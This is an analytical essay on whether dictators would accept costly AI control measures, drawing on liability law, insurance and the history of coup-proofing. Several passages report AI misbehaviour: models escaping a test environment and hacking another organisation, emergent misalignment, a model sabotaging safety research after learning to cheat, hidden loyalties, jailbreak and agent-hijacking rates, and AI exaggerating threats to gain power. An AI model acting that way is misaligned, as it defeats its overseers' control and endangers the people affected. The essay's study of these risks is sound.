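- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make AI developers and operators liable for hacking by their agents, under both civil and criminal law (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, gives the outline).
- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports.
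- A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The European Union is further ahead. From 9 December 2026, a new directive makes it easier to get compensation for harm from defective software, including AI. But only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

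### Compulsory insurance

A company that might go bankrupt has little reason to buy liability insurance, because much of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. Governments could require AI companies to buy it. In the trillion-dollar example, a fair premium for full cover would start at $1 billion. If the insurer could see every precaution and adjusted the premium to match, the company would spend the full $129 million on control, lowering the premium to $40 million.

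If the insurer couldn't see the precautions, the company would gain nothing from them. It would spend nothing on them and leave the risk at 1 in 1,000, when without insurance it would have reduced the risk to 1 in 2,500. Shavell points out this danger, although he adds that a high premium might persuade a company not to take up the activity. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) considers requiring companies to own a minimum amount of assets instead, but this can shut out small companies that ought to be allowed to operate.

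Insurers can probably check whether a company isolates its test environment, but they can't yet measure whether a model will try to escape. Outside evaluators of the kind Amodei wants might eventually be able to measure this for them. Insurers seem wary for now. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies. The law firm Clyde & Co, in *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), treats it as an open question whether cyber insurers will cover break-ins by AI models as they cover ordinary ones.

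Nobody could sell a trillion-dollar policy. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had between $700 billion and $800 billion of capital in 2025, and they also need it for hurricanes and earthquakes. American law requires each nuclear plant's operator to buy about $500 million of insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which brings the total coverage to around $16 billion. A similar scheme for AI could pay for many break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but it would cover less than 2% of a trillion-dollar loss.

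For larger harms, Shavell discusses two remedies that don't depend on how much a company owns. Regulators can require precautions in advance if they know which ones work. Criminal penalties, like those in the Hawley–Murphy bill, can put executives in prison, which would bring their personal risk closer to a dictator's. Neither liability nor criminal penalties can deter anyone from causing a disaster that no courts would survive.

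## AI that obeys the ruler and AI that is safe for everyone

So far, spending on control has counted as one thing, whoever pays for it and why. But a ruler who pays to control AI may want something that does other people little good. What he wants is obedience, whereas broadly safe AI would stay correctable but refuse to do serious harm for him. A system can have both properties, either or neither:

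| | Broadly safe | Not broadly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient to the ruler | A flood-forecasting model that runs any forecast he asks for | An armed drone that fires on protesters when he orders it to |
| Not obedient to the ruler | A military planning system that refuses to plan the arrest of parliament, but lets its operators switch it off | An agent that breaks out of its test environment and hacks another organisation, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 |

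The flood model is both obedient and safe only because it cannot do anything that would seriously hurt anyone. An AI system that can run a police force or design a weapon cannot both follow every order and refuse the harmful ones, so a ruler has to choose between a system that always obeys and one that is safe for everyone.

The drone is perfectly controllable, so a dictator who wants controllable AI for selfish reasons may work hard to get it and end up with AI like the drone.

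The planning system's refusal only delays its operators if they can retrain it to obey. A system they can't retrain is harder to correct, which would be dangerous if it had bad goals. Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, a model may decline an order, somewhat like a conscientious objector, but should not deceive its overseers or resist being shut down. Protection against a bad operator therefore depends largely on whoever controls the retraining.

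### Work that serves both purposes

Making AI obey a ruler and making it safe for everyone involve much of the same engineering. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that alignment methods, which make a model behave as its developers intend, work for whatever goal the developers choose. The same training methods can stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb or from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre.

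| Work | Helps make AI obedient | Helps make AI broadly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable instruction-following | Yes | Yes |
| Dependable shutdown | Yes | Yes |
| Security against theft and tampering | Yes | Yes |
| Tests for concealed loyalties | Yes, if the ruler trusts the testers | Yes |
| Refusal of unlawful orders | No | Yes |
| Audits by outsiders who can publish | Hardly | Yes |
| Loyalty to a named person | Yes | No |

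A ruler's best selfish reason to fund research that helps everyone is probably the risk that his AI is secretly loyal to someone else. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that somebody could build an AI system that passes its security tests while secretly serving a small group. A dictator has to worry that a general, a foreign supplier or the developer has built such a loyalty into his system. Techniques for finding hidden loyalties should also help to find goals that a model has picked up by accident, one of the main worries about loss of control.

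Good tests need deep access to the model. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to the model failed. A dictator who gave outsiders that much access would also let them see what he had trained the model to do, so he would prefer to use his own people, who may never share their findings with outsiders.

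The ruler might also skip the tests and just watch whether the system does as he says. Forethought points out that someone could stage a coup with AI that only pretends to share their aims, and that the AI could later seize power itself. Such a system would look obedient until then.

Even a ruler's sincere efforts to control AI solve only part of the problem for his subjects. Suppose they face a 10% risk of catastrophe from loss of control and, independently, a 10% risk from orders that the ruler gives. The clear-sighted autocrat of the worked example lowers the first risk to 0.25% but leaves the second unchanged, so the total falls from 19% to about 10%. Foreigners may do better, because most repression happens at home. Other governments may therefore have more reason than the ruler's own people to rely on his interest in control, unless he uses the AI against them.

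### What delay costs a ruler who needs repression

A dictator needs other people to carry out repression, and they may refuse. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and spent years in prison for it. Other commanders obeyed, but a ruler can't know in advance how many will. Forethought describes how AI could remove this dependence by letting a leader replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal to him alone. Rulers already accept weaker armies in return for loyal ones, so they have an obvious reason to want such systems. They would consider an AI system that refused to shoot protesters defective, just as they would an officer like Xu.

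The best evidence of demand for AI in repression comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China. The study matched records of local unrest with purchases by local police, and then with the software the suppliers developed. The data included 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts between 2013 and 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

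Police bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area, with most of the increase coming in the following quarter. This correlation could be misleading if, for example, booming cities had both more protests and more technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked separately at unrest that the weather could explain, since rain keeps protesters at home but has no obvious effect on police budgets, and found about the same results.

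The technology also seems to have worked, since weather that normally brings people out to protest led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI. Purchases by other parts of local government made no such difference, so the explanation probably isn't that these places were richer or more modern. Police forces that bought more facial recognition also hired fewer staff afterwards, and a larger share of those hires were for skilled desk jobs.

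Suppliers gained as well. Two years after its first police contract in an area with a lot of recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products (48.6%) than it otherwise would have. Some were for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that companies without contracts lost out. They don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI, and they describe most of the new products as small advances.

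Delaying this kind of tool endangers an autocrat in a way that it doesn't endanger an elected leader. If better surveillance would cut the average autocrat's yearly risk of losing power from 14% to 5%, as in the earlier example, waiting a year to make the system more controllable leaves his risk of being overthrown that year nine percentage points higher. If he thinks losing power to an AI is as bad as losing it to a rival, he should wait only if the delay lowers the risk from AI by more than nine points. If the total risk from AI is 10%, the delay would have to remove almost all of it, which hardly any precaution could do. A secure monarch whose yearly risk would fall only from 5% to 3% needs just a two-point improvement to justify waiting, so he can be much more careful.

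A serious objection to applying this to advanced AI is that a facial-recognition system isn't going to escape anyone's control. A dictator could buy all he wanted and still be very cautious about more capable models. The conflict arises only when he wants AI for jobs that need general ability, such as reading everyone's messages, working out who is organising whom and deciding what to do about it. Those are natural next steps for a security service, but *AI-tocracy* has no data on them.

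### Punishing the innocent or missing the opponent

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that rulers will get less from such systems than they hope. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for suspicion. A low threshold leads the police to punish many innocent people, who become angry, while a high one lets real opponents escape notice.

The arithmetic is unforgiving because real opponents are rare. Let r be the share of the population who are real opponents, t the share of them that the system flags, and f the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. The proportion of flagged people who are real opponents is then

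r·t / (r·t + (1 − r)·f)

The first row below is Anastasopoulos and Lian's hypothetical example of a million people, ten of them real threats, and a system that is 99% accurate. The other rows show what might happen with a higher threshold or a far better system.

| System | t | f | Opponents missed | Innocents flagged | Flagged people who are real opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% accurate | 99% | 1% | 0 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
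| Higher threshold | 50% | 0.1% | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Far better system | 99% | 0.001% | 0 | 10 | 50% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of computing power can change this. That claim is too strong, because the problem nearly disappears in the last row. But they have good reasons to doubt that a real system would reach that point. Opponents learn what the system detects and avoid it by using code words or leaving their phones at home, and officials adjust the data to please their superiors.

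Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's zero-covid policy. Phone health codes turned green, yellow or red, and red could mean confinement at home. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest over their frozen savings. The system obeyed local officials, and their abuse of it embarrassed the central government. Protests against the lockdowns spread to many cities that November, and Beijing abandoned most of the restrictions on 7 December. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings between harshness and retreat "threshold whiplash". But their evidence consists of cases like this one, and zero-covid also collapsed because it was damaging the economy and could no longer contain the virus.

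This contradicts *AI-tocracy* less than it might seem to. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying people the police already suspect, which is mostly what facial recognition does, but they are sceptical about using it to search a whole population for unknown opponents.

The many false alarms matter for loss of control because someone has to check them. Human checking is slow, and Anastasopoulos and Lian note that it takes away the speed and scale that made AI attractive. A ruler who feels threatened will be tempted to let the system act on its alerts without human review, which would remove the people most likely to notice if it started to go wrong.

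### Whose control "human control" means

In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI in the magazine of the country's internet regulator. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he warned that hostile forces were using AI-generated text, video and fake accounts to spread political rumours, and called this "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security".

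That is the first of six risks in the essay. The others are cyberattacks, spying and data leaks, foreign restrictions on technology, disruption to the way the state governs society, and changes in warfare. None of the six is AI escaping human control, though some details in the Chinese text, which appears in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), come close. Chen mentions popular open-source agents that let outsiders take over a user's device, and automated decisions for which it is hard to hold anyone responsible. But the fear about the agents is that the wrong person will be in control.

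Chen runs an agency that hunts spies and protects the Communist Party's rule, so his list reflects his job and shouldn't be taken as the whole government's view. A People's Daily commentary from that month, *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”* (2026), compares AI to a very fast horse that could escape human control if it had no reins. It calls for measures against loss of control to keep up with the technology. But it also says that AI has no will of its own, and that the danger depends on who uses it, how and for what.

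Chinese leaders have promised for years to keep AI "controllable". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged from context that they had long used the word to mean national security and the state's authority over AI, more than technical safety. Chinese experts have since paid more attention to loss of control, including in a 2025 framework from the country's leading AI standards body. But China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cautions that the Party's political goals remain central, and that freer societies would consider parts of the official idea of safety unsafe.

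"Human control" combines two demands. The first, which nearly everybody supports, is that people rather than machines should decide. The second is about which people decide, and a Chinese security minister wants it to be the Party, not its critics or an American supplier. An AI system that refused to help arrest dissidents would meet the first demand if its operators could still shut it down, but it would not meet the minister's second demand.

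Foreign governments can still cooperate with China on keeping AI controllable. Chen wants a national platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning. If its operators look for runaway agents, such a platform could in principle detect one as easily as a rumour campaign.

### Whether training for obedience makes AI less safe

The ruler's two wishes might also conflict inside the model. Ball and Hackemann describe how much training Chinese developers have to devote to politics. The internet regulator reportedly requires them to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test a model's answers, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that it must refuse to answer. About half of the questions it must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Party. Like the safety tax, this work is an extra burden on developers, but it serves to protect the Party from its critics.

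An experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025 gives one reason to expect worse side effects. They trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with undisclosed security holes. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, including the suggestion that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful answers to these questions. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment, and other teams soon produced it by training models on bad medical advice and reckless financial tips.

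The details of political training matter because what a model generalises from its training seems to depend on how it interprets the behaviour it learns. When the users in Betley's examples said that they needed insecure code for a class on computer security, the model learned to write the same code but didn't become malicious. Similarly, Anthropic found later that year that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks sabotaged safety research in 12% of trials, but most of the bad behaviour disappeared if the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in this case.

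On this reading, teaching a model to decline questions about Tiananmen because the law forbids them may do little damage to its behavior elsewhere. Teaching it to lie to citizens or trick them into incriminating themselves is much closer to training it on the insecure code. But a state could describe even that as a patriotic duty, and these experiments don't show whether that framing would prevent the damage.

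Chinese models provide some evidence on the milder kind of training. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, normally wrote code with serious security holes 19% of the time. When the request said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27%. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. CrowdStrike suggested emergent misalignment as one possible cause. This could have happened without anyone ordering DeepSeek to sabotage Tibetan factories. Beijing is unlikely to want it, because it governs Tibet and would have to deal with the faulty software.

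Censorship doesn't seem to have reduced the model's general ability much. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 came close to the best American reasoning model in mathematics. The American company Perplexity then retrained it to answer questions on about 300 censored topics, and reported practically the same scores in mathematics and reasoning. The scores should have changed if the censorship had done serious damage or been difficult to remove. But Perplexity could remove only the censorship added after the initial training. Any gaps in the original data would remain, and they may mislead a ruler who relies on the model.

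A bigger worry is that developers can train a model very well on politics and badly on everything else. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that a common trick for getting around safeguards made DeepSeek's most secure model comply with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work. CAISI has an obvious interest in making Chinese models look bad, but the differences are large. An agent that strangers can hijack isn't even obedient, so a ruler who understood this would want it fixed as much as anyone would. But the regulator's refusal lists concentrated on speech, which the Party feared most at the time.

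This evidence suggests that training a model to be politically loyal does not by itself make it secure, and occasionally makes it behave badly in ways that nobody asked for. It does not suggest that censored models are harder to correct or shut down, so it does not show that political obedience is incompatible with safety.

### Elected governments and owners want obedience too

People other than dictators also want AI to do as they say. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems for policing, surveillance and similar purposes in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found many of the same features helping authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, including pooled government data, gaps in regulation and human reviewers who didn't do their job. They had expected these features to differ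 greatly between types of regime. Six cases can't establish how common these problems are, and the same feature may do much more harm where no court can intervene, but a surveillance system can be harmful under an elected government too.

Elon Musk's chatbot Grok is the best-known example of AI that follows its owner. Ball and Hackemann recount that Musk publicly promised to fix answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence, and that Grok's tone soon changed. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ball and Hackemann think this was deliberate, but Musk's company xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions.

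That July, users noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on controversial subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians, although its published instructions didn't tell it to. It apparently did so because it identified Musk as its owner and gave his opinion priority, so a model may become loyal to a named person without anyone requesting it. Grok also praised Hitler that month, after xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction. The episode fits the worry that a narrow political adjustment can have much wider effects, although here it took only a changed instruction, without retraining.

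Elected governments have more power than Musk to insist on the AI they want. Ball and Hackemann note that the Trump administration has pressed companies to change their models to suit its politics, for example on diversity. The most serious dispute was over military use. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted AI contracts to allow any lawful use. Anthropic, whose model Claude the Pentagon was already using on classified networks, insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without a human decision. When Anthropic refused in February to drop them, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth labelled the company a risk to the military supply chain.

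The Pentagon reasonably argued that voters elect a government, not Anthropic, to run the armed forces. If a supplier can veto a lawful operation, the government has lost some control of its own weapons, and a less scrupulous supplier could abuse the same power. Anthropic replied that AI wasn't reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that surveillance law didn't yet account for what AI could do.

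A demand for any lawful use is also narrower than a demand for total obedience, but how much narrower depends on who decides what is lawful. Forethought imagines a country that, rushing to match a rival, trains military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which takes priority. In some situations, the robots would carry out illegal orders. If the executive branch interprets the law for itself, quickly and in secret, a system that obeys every lawful order may behave much like one that obeys the president.

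The aftermath was unlike what would happen in a dictatorship. Anthropic publicly criticised the government and sued it. In March a federal judge in California suspended the measures against the company, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. Chinese entrepreneurs have much less freedom to challenge their government. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view for about three months after he criticised financial regulators in 2020. Beraja and colleagues cite his case as an example of the risks that even the most successful Chinese entrepreneurs face.

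Anthropic's refusal did more to protect its own principles than to limit the Pentagon. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified work. OpenAI said its contract contained similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the company had also accepted the phrase Anthropic rejected, which allowed the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes.

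## What coup-proofing shows about the price rulers pay for loyalty

Rulers have long had to decide how much power to give armed subordinates, and many settled for a weaker army in order to have one they trusted. This is probably the best historical evidence that an autocrat would give up capability for control, and might therefore accept a safety tax on AI.

### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites Svolik's finding that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. In the simple version of the dilemma, a foreign threat makes the problem worse because the ruler needs a stronger army.

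McMahon and Slantchev think the simple version is wrong, because a general who seizes power also inherits the foreign enemy. In their model, the army has a chance w of beating that enemy and a chance s of succeeding in a coup. An attempted coup costs the general c. His life under the present ruler is worth b, where ruling the country himself would be worth 1, and he gets nothing if he loses to either opponent. He gains by attempting a coup if

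w·(s − b) > c

Suppose a coup would succeed 80% of the time, b is 0.25 and c is 0.3. If the army would beat a weak foreign enemy 80% of the time, the left side is 0.44 and the general attempts a coup. If the army would beat a stronger enemy only half the time, the left side falls to 0.275 and he stays loyal, because ruling is worth less to him when the country may well lose a war.

A ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always keep the army just weak enough to make a coup unattractive, although it may then be too weak to defend the country. In the model, coups happen only because the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. If the ruler overestimates the threat, he makes the army strong enough to overthrow him, and if he underestimates it, the army stays loyal but is too weak to deal with the enemy.

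### How rulers protect themselves from their armies

Coup-proofing means organising armed forces so that they cannot overthrow the ruler. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) describes how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did it. Officers attempted 55 coups in Arab states between 1949 and 1980, and about half succeeded.

The rulers of these three countries gave the most sensitive posts to relatives and to members of their own tribe or sect. They also built a second army, which guarded the capital and reported directly to the ruler rather than through the defence ministry. It only had to be strong enough to stop plotters from taking the palace quickly, not to win a civil war. Several security agencies watched the army and each other. Iraq's rulers had learned the value of having more than one agency after their only security chief, Nazim Kzar, came close to overthrowing the government in 1973.

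Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, also describes limits on training, communication and command. A regime that fears coups may ban exercises with live ammunition, discourage officers from talking to one another, and make them ask headquarters for permission even in small matters. Talmadge thinks these rulers often suppress military skill, because an officer who wins battles could also lead a conspiracy. But Quinlivan thinks they encourage it, because skilled officers understand how hard a coup would be and make detailed plans that the security agencies can discover.

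Coup-proofing seems to work, but not completely. Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012), which covers the world from 1961 to 2000, finds that rival forces and generous military funding both deter coups. De Bruin's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état* reports that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who have rival forces. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, however, finds that although coups in the Middle East and North Africa became rarer after 1950, long-serving rulers still ran a high risk of falling to one.

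### What loyalty costs in battle

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) argue in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* that coup-proofing weakens leadership and initiative and makes it harder for units to work together. They used data on battlefield outcomes to test whether an army fights worse the more coup-proofed it is relative to its opponent. Using a different dataset, Narang and Talmadge find in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* that coup-proofing regimes are substantially less likely to win wars against other states, even after controlling for material strength and regime type.

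Regimes that fear coups may also have bad armies for other reasons, such as corruption, that are hard to measure statistically. Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* deals with this by comparing similar countries at war with each other. North and South Vietnam had similar populations, were about equally poor and had both been under French rule. Politicians interfered heavily in both armies, but only the South's leaders had much reason to fear a coup. Officers tried to overthrow President Ngo Dinh Diem in 1960 and succeeded in 1963, and the generals who later ruled the country had been plotters themselves.

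Diem bypassed the general staff by sending orders from his palace to corps and division commanders. He and a later president, Nguyen Van Thieu, moved commanders around often and kept separate chains of command for the marines, rangers and airborne troops, so that no single officer could control them all. The head of the American advisers complained in 1957 that officers who did their jobs well lost their posts. In the first half of 1969, in the middle of the war, 66% of the South's manoeuvre battalions did no training, and only 4% did a month or more.

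The South's 1st Division is the most convincing part of the comparison. It faced the enemy near the northern border, too far from Saigon to be much use in a coup, and the South's leaders let it prepare properly for war. Talmadge (2011), in *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, finds that it fought about as well as Northern units. This suggests that the South could have had a much better army, and that its leaders gave up a lot of fighting ability to protect themselves, even though defeat would end their state, as it did in 1975.

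Syria also sacrificed military effectiveness for loyalty in 1973. Egypt and Syria had each received several hundred modern Soviet tanks shortly before they attacked Israel. Egypt gave its new tanks to the units that led the offensive. According to Quinlivan, Syria gave them to the president's guard and to divisions it held in reserve, so the troops who made the surprise first assault had older ones.

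### Why insecure rulers choose less able ministers

A ruler can also choose less able advisers because they are more likely to be loyal. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this in *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011). In their model, a well-informed minister can tell which of the ruler's enemies are likely to win, so he knows when he would gain from betrayal. A less able minister has more reason to stay loyal because he can't judge this.

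Suppose half of all plots are strong and succeed 80% of the time, and half are weak and succeed 20% of the time. A minister who joins a successful plot gets 100, and one who joins a failed plot gets nothing. A minister who can't tell the plots apart expects 50 from joining one, so a salary of just over 50 keeps him loyal. An able minister can tell them apart and expects 80 from a strong plot, so his loyalty costs just over 80. If the ruler were more secure, and even strong plots succeeded only 40% of the time, he could keep the able minister for just over 40. Insecure rulers therefore have the most reason to hire mediocre people. They still avoid complete fools, who would waste resources on enemies that pose no danger.

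McMahon and Slantchev object that an incompetent minister also makes the enemy more likely to win. They argue that a ruler does better to hire the most able general and give him fewer troops, because he has to pay for troops but not for ability. As evidence, they traced the 27 men who served in Iraq's high command under Saddam Hussein in the last two years of its war with Iran. After the war, when Saddam needed them less, 19 kept their posts or were promoted. Two others retired, two died, and the fate of the remaining four is unknown. The sample is small and excludes lower ranks, but it counts against the idea that dictators always get rid of good generals once the danger has passed.

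The two sides agree that a ruler gives up strength for security, but disagree about whether he gives up ability or resources. With AI, he could likewise use a less capable model, or use the best one available and restrict its access to weapons, networks and computing power. McMahon and Slantchev's argument favours restricting access. But the more capable the system, the less a ruler can rely on restrictions alone. A general can't easily raise another division by himself, while a capable AI system may be able to get more access than anyone gave it, as OpenAI's models did when they broke out of their test environment in July 2026.

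### Familiar coups and an unfamiliar danger

If Diem would accept a worse army in the middle of a war to avoid being overthrown, a dictator today might accept worse AI to avoid losing control of it. A ruler displaced by AI could face the same exile, prison or death as other fallen rulers.

But rulers take coups seriously because they have seen so many. Many of them, including Hafez al-Assad of Syria, took power in coups themselves, and Quinlivan describes them as adapting the tools they had used to do it. Talmadge expects regimes to coup-proof most where there has been a coup or an attempt in living memory. AI has never overthrown a ruler, so by that standard no ruler has a reason to protect himself against it.

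A near miss might change this. Iraq multiplied its security agencies after a failed coup, so a dictator might spend more on control after an AI system in his own government did something alarming. He would probably learn less from an accident at an American company, which he could blame on American carelessness.

Talmadge argues that rulers make preventing coups a higher priority than dealing with insurgencies, protests and most wars because a coup can be over in hours, while the other dangers usually leave time to respond. A sudden AI takeover, like a coup, would leave little time to respond. If people instead lose control gradually, by handing over one decision after another, the danger is more like the decay of a state, which rulers tend to put off dealing with.

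### Measures that work on people

Most coup-proofing exploits what officers want and fear. An officer from the ruler's own tribe stays loyal because he would lose his privileges if the ruler fell, and plotters hesitate because the guard might kill them. An AI system has no tribe or pension, and it may not care about being switched off. Some of the measures have useful counterparts for AI anyway:

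| Measure against coups | Counterpart for AI | Does it help against misbehaving AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion by loyalty | Loyal engineers and operators | No, and they may miss more faults |
| Rival forces | Separate AI systems that check each other | Somewhat, if their faults differ |
| Limits on training | A less capable model | Yes |
| Limits on communication | Systems cut off from networks and each other | Yes, if the isolation holds |
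| Command kept at the top | Human approval of important actions | Yes, if the person understands the action |
| Informers | Monitoring of what the system does | Yes, if the monitors look for faults as well as disloyalty |

A ruler who coup-proofed an AI programme might well put a trusted relative in charge, choose engineers for their politics and forbid laboratories to compare notes. This would make it harder for an engineer to build a secret loyalty to someone else into the AI, but also harder for anyone to notice that the same fault had appeared in several laboratories. Coup-proofing could therefore make loss of control over the AI more likely.

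The ruler's lack of information is another weakness. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, coups happen because the general understands the foreign threat better than the ruler does. If AI systems did most of the threat assessment, they would have the same advantage over both the ruler and the general. An AI system seeking more computing power or weapons could get them by exaggerating the threat.

Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* gives a different reason for rulers to fear competent armies. Such armies often survive a change of regime, so they have little motive to save the ruler from a popular uprising. AI is an extreme case, because the same system could immediately work for the ruler's successor. A dictator aware of this might insist on a system that worked only for him, perhaps with a key that nobody else held. That would help keep the system obedient to him, but it wouldn't make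 other people any safer from it.

### What happens when a foreign threat grows

Rulers sometimes stop sacrificing military effectiveness for loyalty when they badly need to win a war. In 1980, Saddam's Republican Guard was a single brigade that protected him from the rest of the army. By 1986 it had about seven. In March 1987, Saddam and his commanders discussed whether their defensive strategy might lose the war with Iran, and the Guard then grew to 28 brigades. Quinlivan notes that it could no longer rely on men from Saddam's home region, so it took competent officers from the regular army and drafted college students. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, attributes Iraq's better performance late in the war to a change in how Saddam saw the threats he faced.

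A dictator who had accepted restrictions on AI would probably drop them in the same way if a rival power pulled ahead. The danger from AI would matter most then, because he would be giving a less restricted system more to do.

A ruler who depended on AI would also have less reason to relax his controls in wartime than Saddam had. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, find that the risk of a coup falls during long wars between states, partly because war makes it harder for plotters to organise. A ruler who trusts his generals more in wartime is therefore taking less risk than it seems, but there is no reason to think that war makes faulty AI behave better.

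Distance protects a ruler from his army better than it would from AI. South Vietnam could risk having a good division on the border because it was a long way from the palace. When Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990, he sent most of the Republican Guard but kept one of its divisions around Baghdad. An AI system on the border could reach the capital in a fraction of a second if a network connected the two.

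Rulers who have already weakened their armies may be especially reluctant to weaken their AI as well. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that such rulers make up for the lost strength by seeking allies or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. AI weapons would be another obvious substitute, because they could provide fighting power without ambitious officers. A dictator who saw AI as the solution to his weak army would see little appeal in a weaker version of it.

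Still, some of the record supports the optimistic view. Talmadge finds that even severe foreign threats usually override the fear of coups only slowly and partially, and South Vietnam never abandoned coup-proofing. A ruler might likewise accept the sacrifices that control over AI requires for a long time, but only if he came to fear AI as much as he fears his generals.

### Guards who turn on the ruler

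Coup-proofing sometimes produces the force that threatens the ruler. When Hafez al-Assad fell ill in late 1983, he began to suspect that his brother Rifaat wanted to replace him. Rifaat commanded the Defence Companies, which Assad had created to protect the regime and which had become the largest force in Damascus. In early 1984 the brothers' troops faced each other in the capital for weeks, until the two men met and Rifaat backed down.

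More recently, Russia's Wagner Group, a private army under the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, fought in Ukraine with government money but outside the normal chain of command. For months Vladimir Putin allowed Prigozhin to feud publicly with the defence ministry. In June 2023 the ministry tried to make Wagner's fighters sign contracts that would have ended the group's independence. Prigozhin's men then occupied a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, shot down several Russian aircraft and drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow before he agreed to turn back. He died in a plane crash two months later.

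Wagner is an imperfect example, because the Kremlin had mainly used it to fight abroad in ways it could deny. The National Guard, which Putin set up in 2016 under a former bodyguard, is much closer to the second armies Quinlivan describes, and it did little to stop the column. But the mutiny shows that it can be dangerous to let an armed group grow outside the regular army and then try to rein it in. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) also notes a significant risk that the army will retaliate when a ruler creates rival forces.

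A dictator could make the same mistake with AI by giving one system control of his guards, cameras and communications to protect him from his generals. The system would need more access to him than any general has, and it would already have that access if it went wrong. Trying to restrict it could also be dangerous if it had goals of its own, because it might act before the restrictions took effect, as Prigozhin did.

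A second system that monitors the first would help if it could do nothing but raise an alarm. If it could also take over weapons or lock people out of buildings, the ruler would have two dangerous systems.

### How to tell whether an autocrat is paying for control

Slow adoption of AI isn't enough to show that a dictator is giving up some of its benefits to keep it controllable. He may lack chips or money, or his officers may be resisting AI to protect their jobs. Strict rules for public chatbots aren't enough to show it either, since they protect him from critics and he gives up little by imposing them.

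It would be much more persuasive if a ruler held back a system because tests suggested it might not stay under control, even though it worked well, his army or secret police wanted it, and he had no doubts about the loyalty of the people running it. Suppose a police system could handle 1,000 cases a day by itself, but only 200 if people reviewed its decisions. A ruler who kept the reviewers would give up 80% of its output. That loss would count as a safety tax if the reviewers were looking for faults in the system, but not if they were only checking that officials weren't using it against him.

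Which systems he restricted would also help show whether he was worried about coups or about losing control of the AI. A ruler worried about coups would restrict his generals' AI and give his own guard the best available. If he was worried about loss of control, he would be at least as strict with the guard's AI, because it could do him the most harm. Restrictions that he kept through a war or after a rival's breakthrough would be stronger evidence than restrictions he adopted when they put him at little disadvantage.

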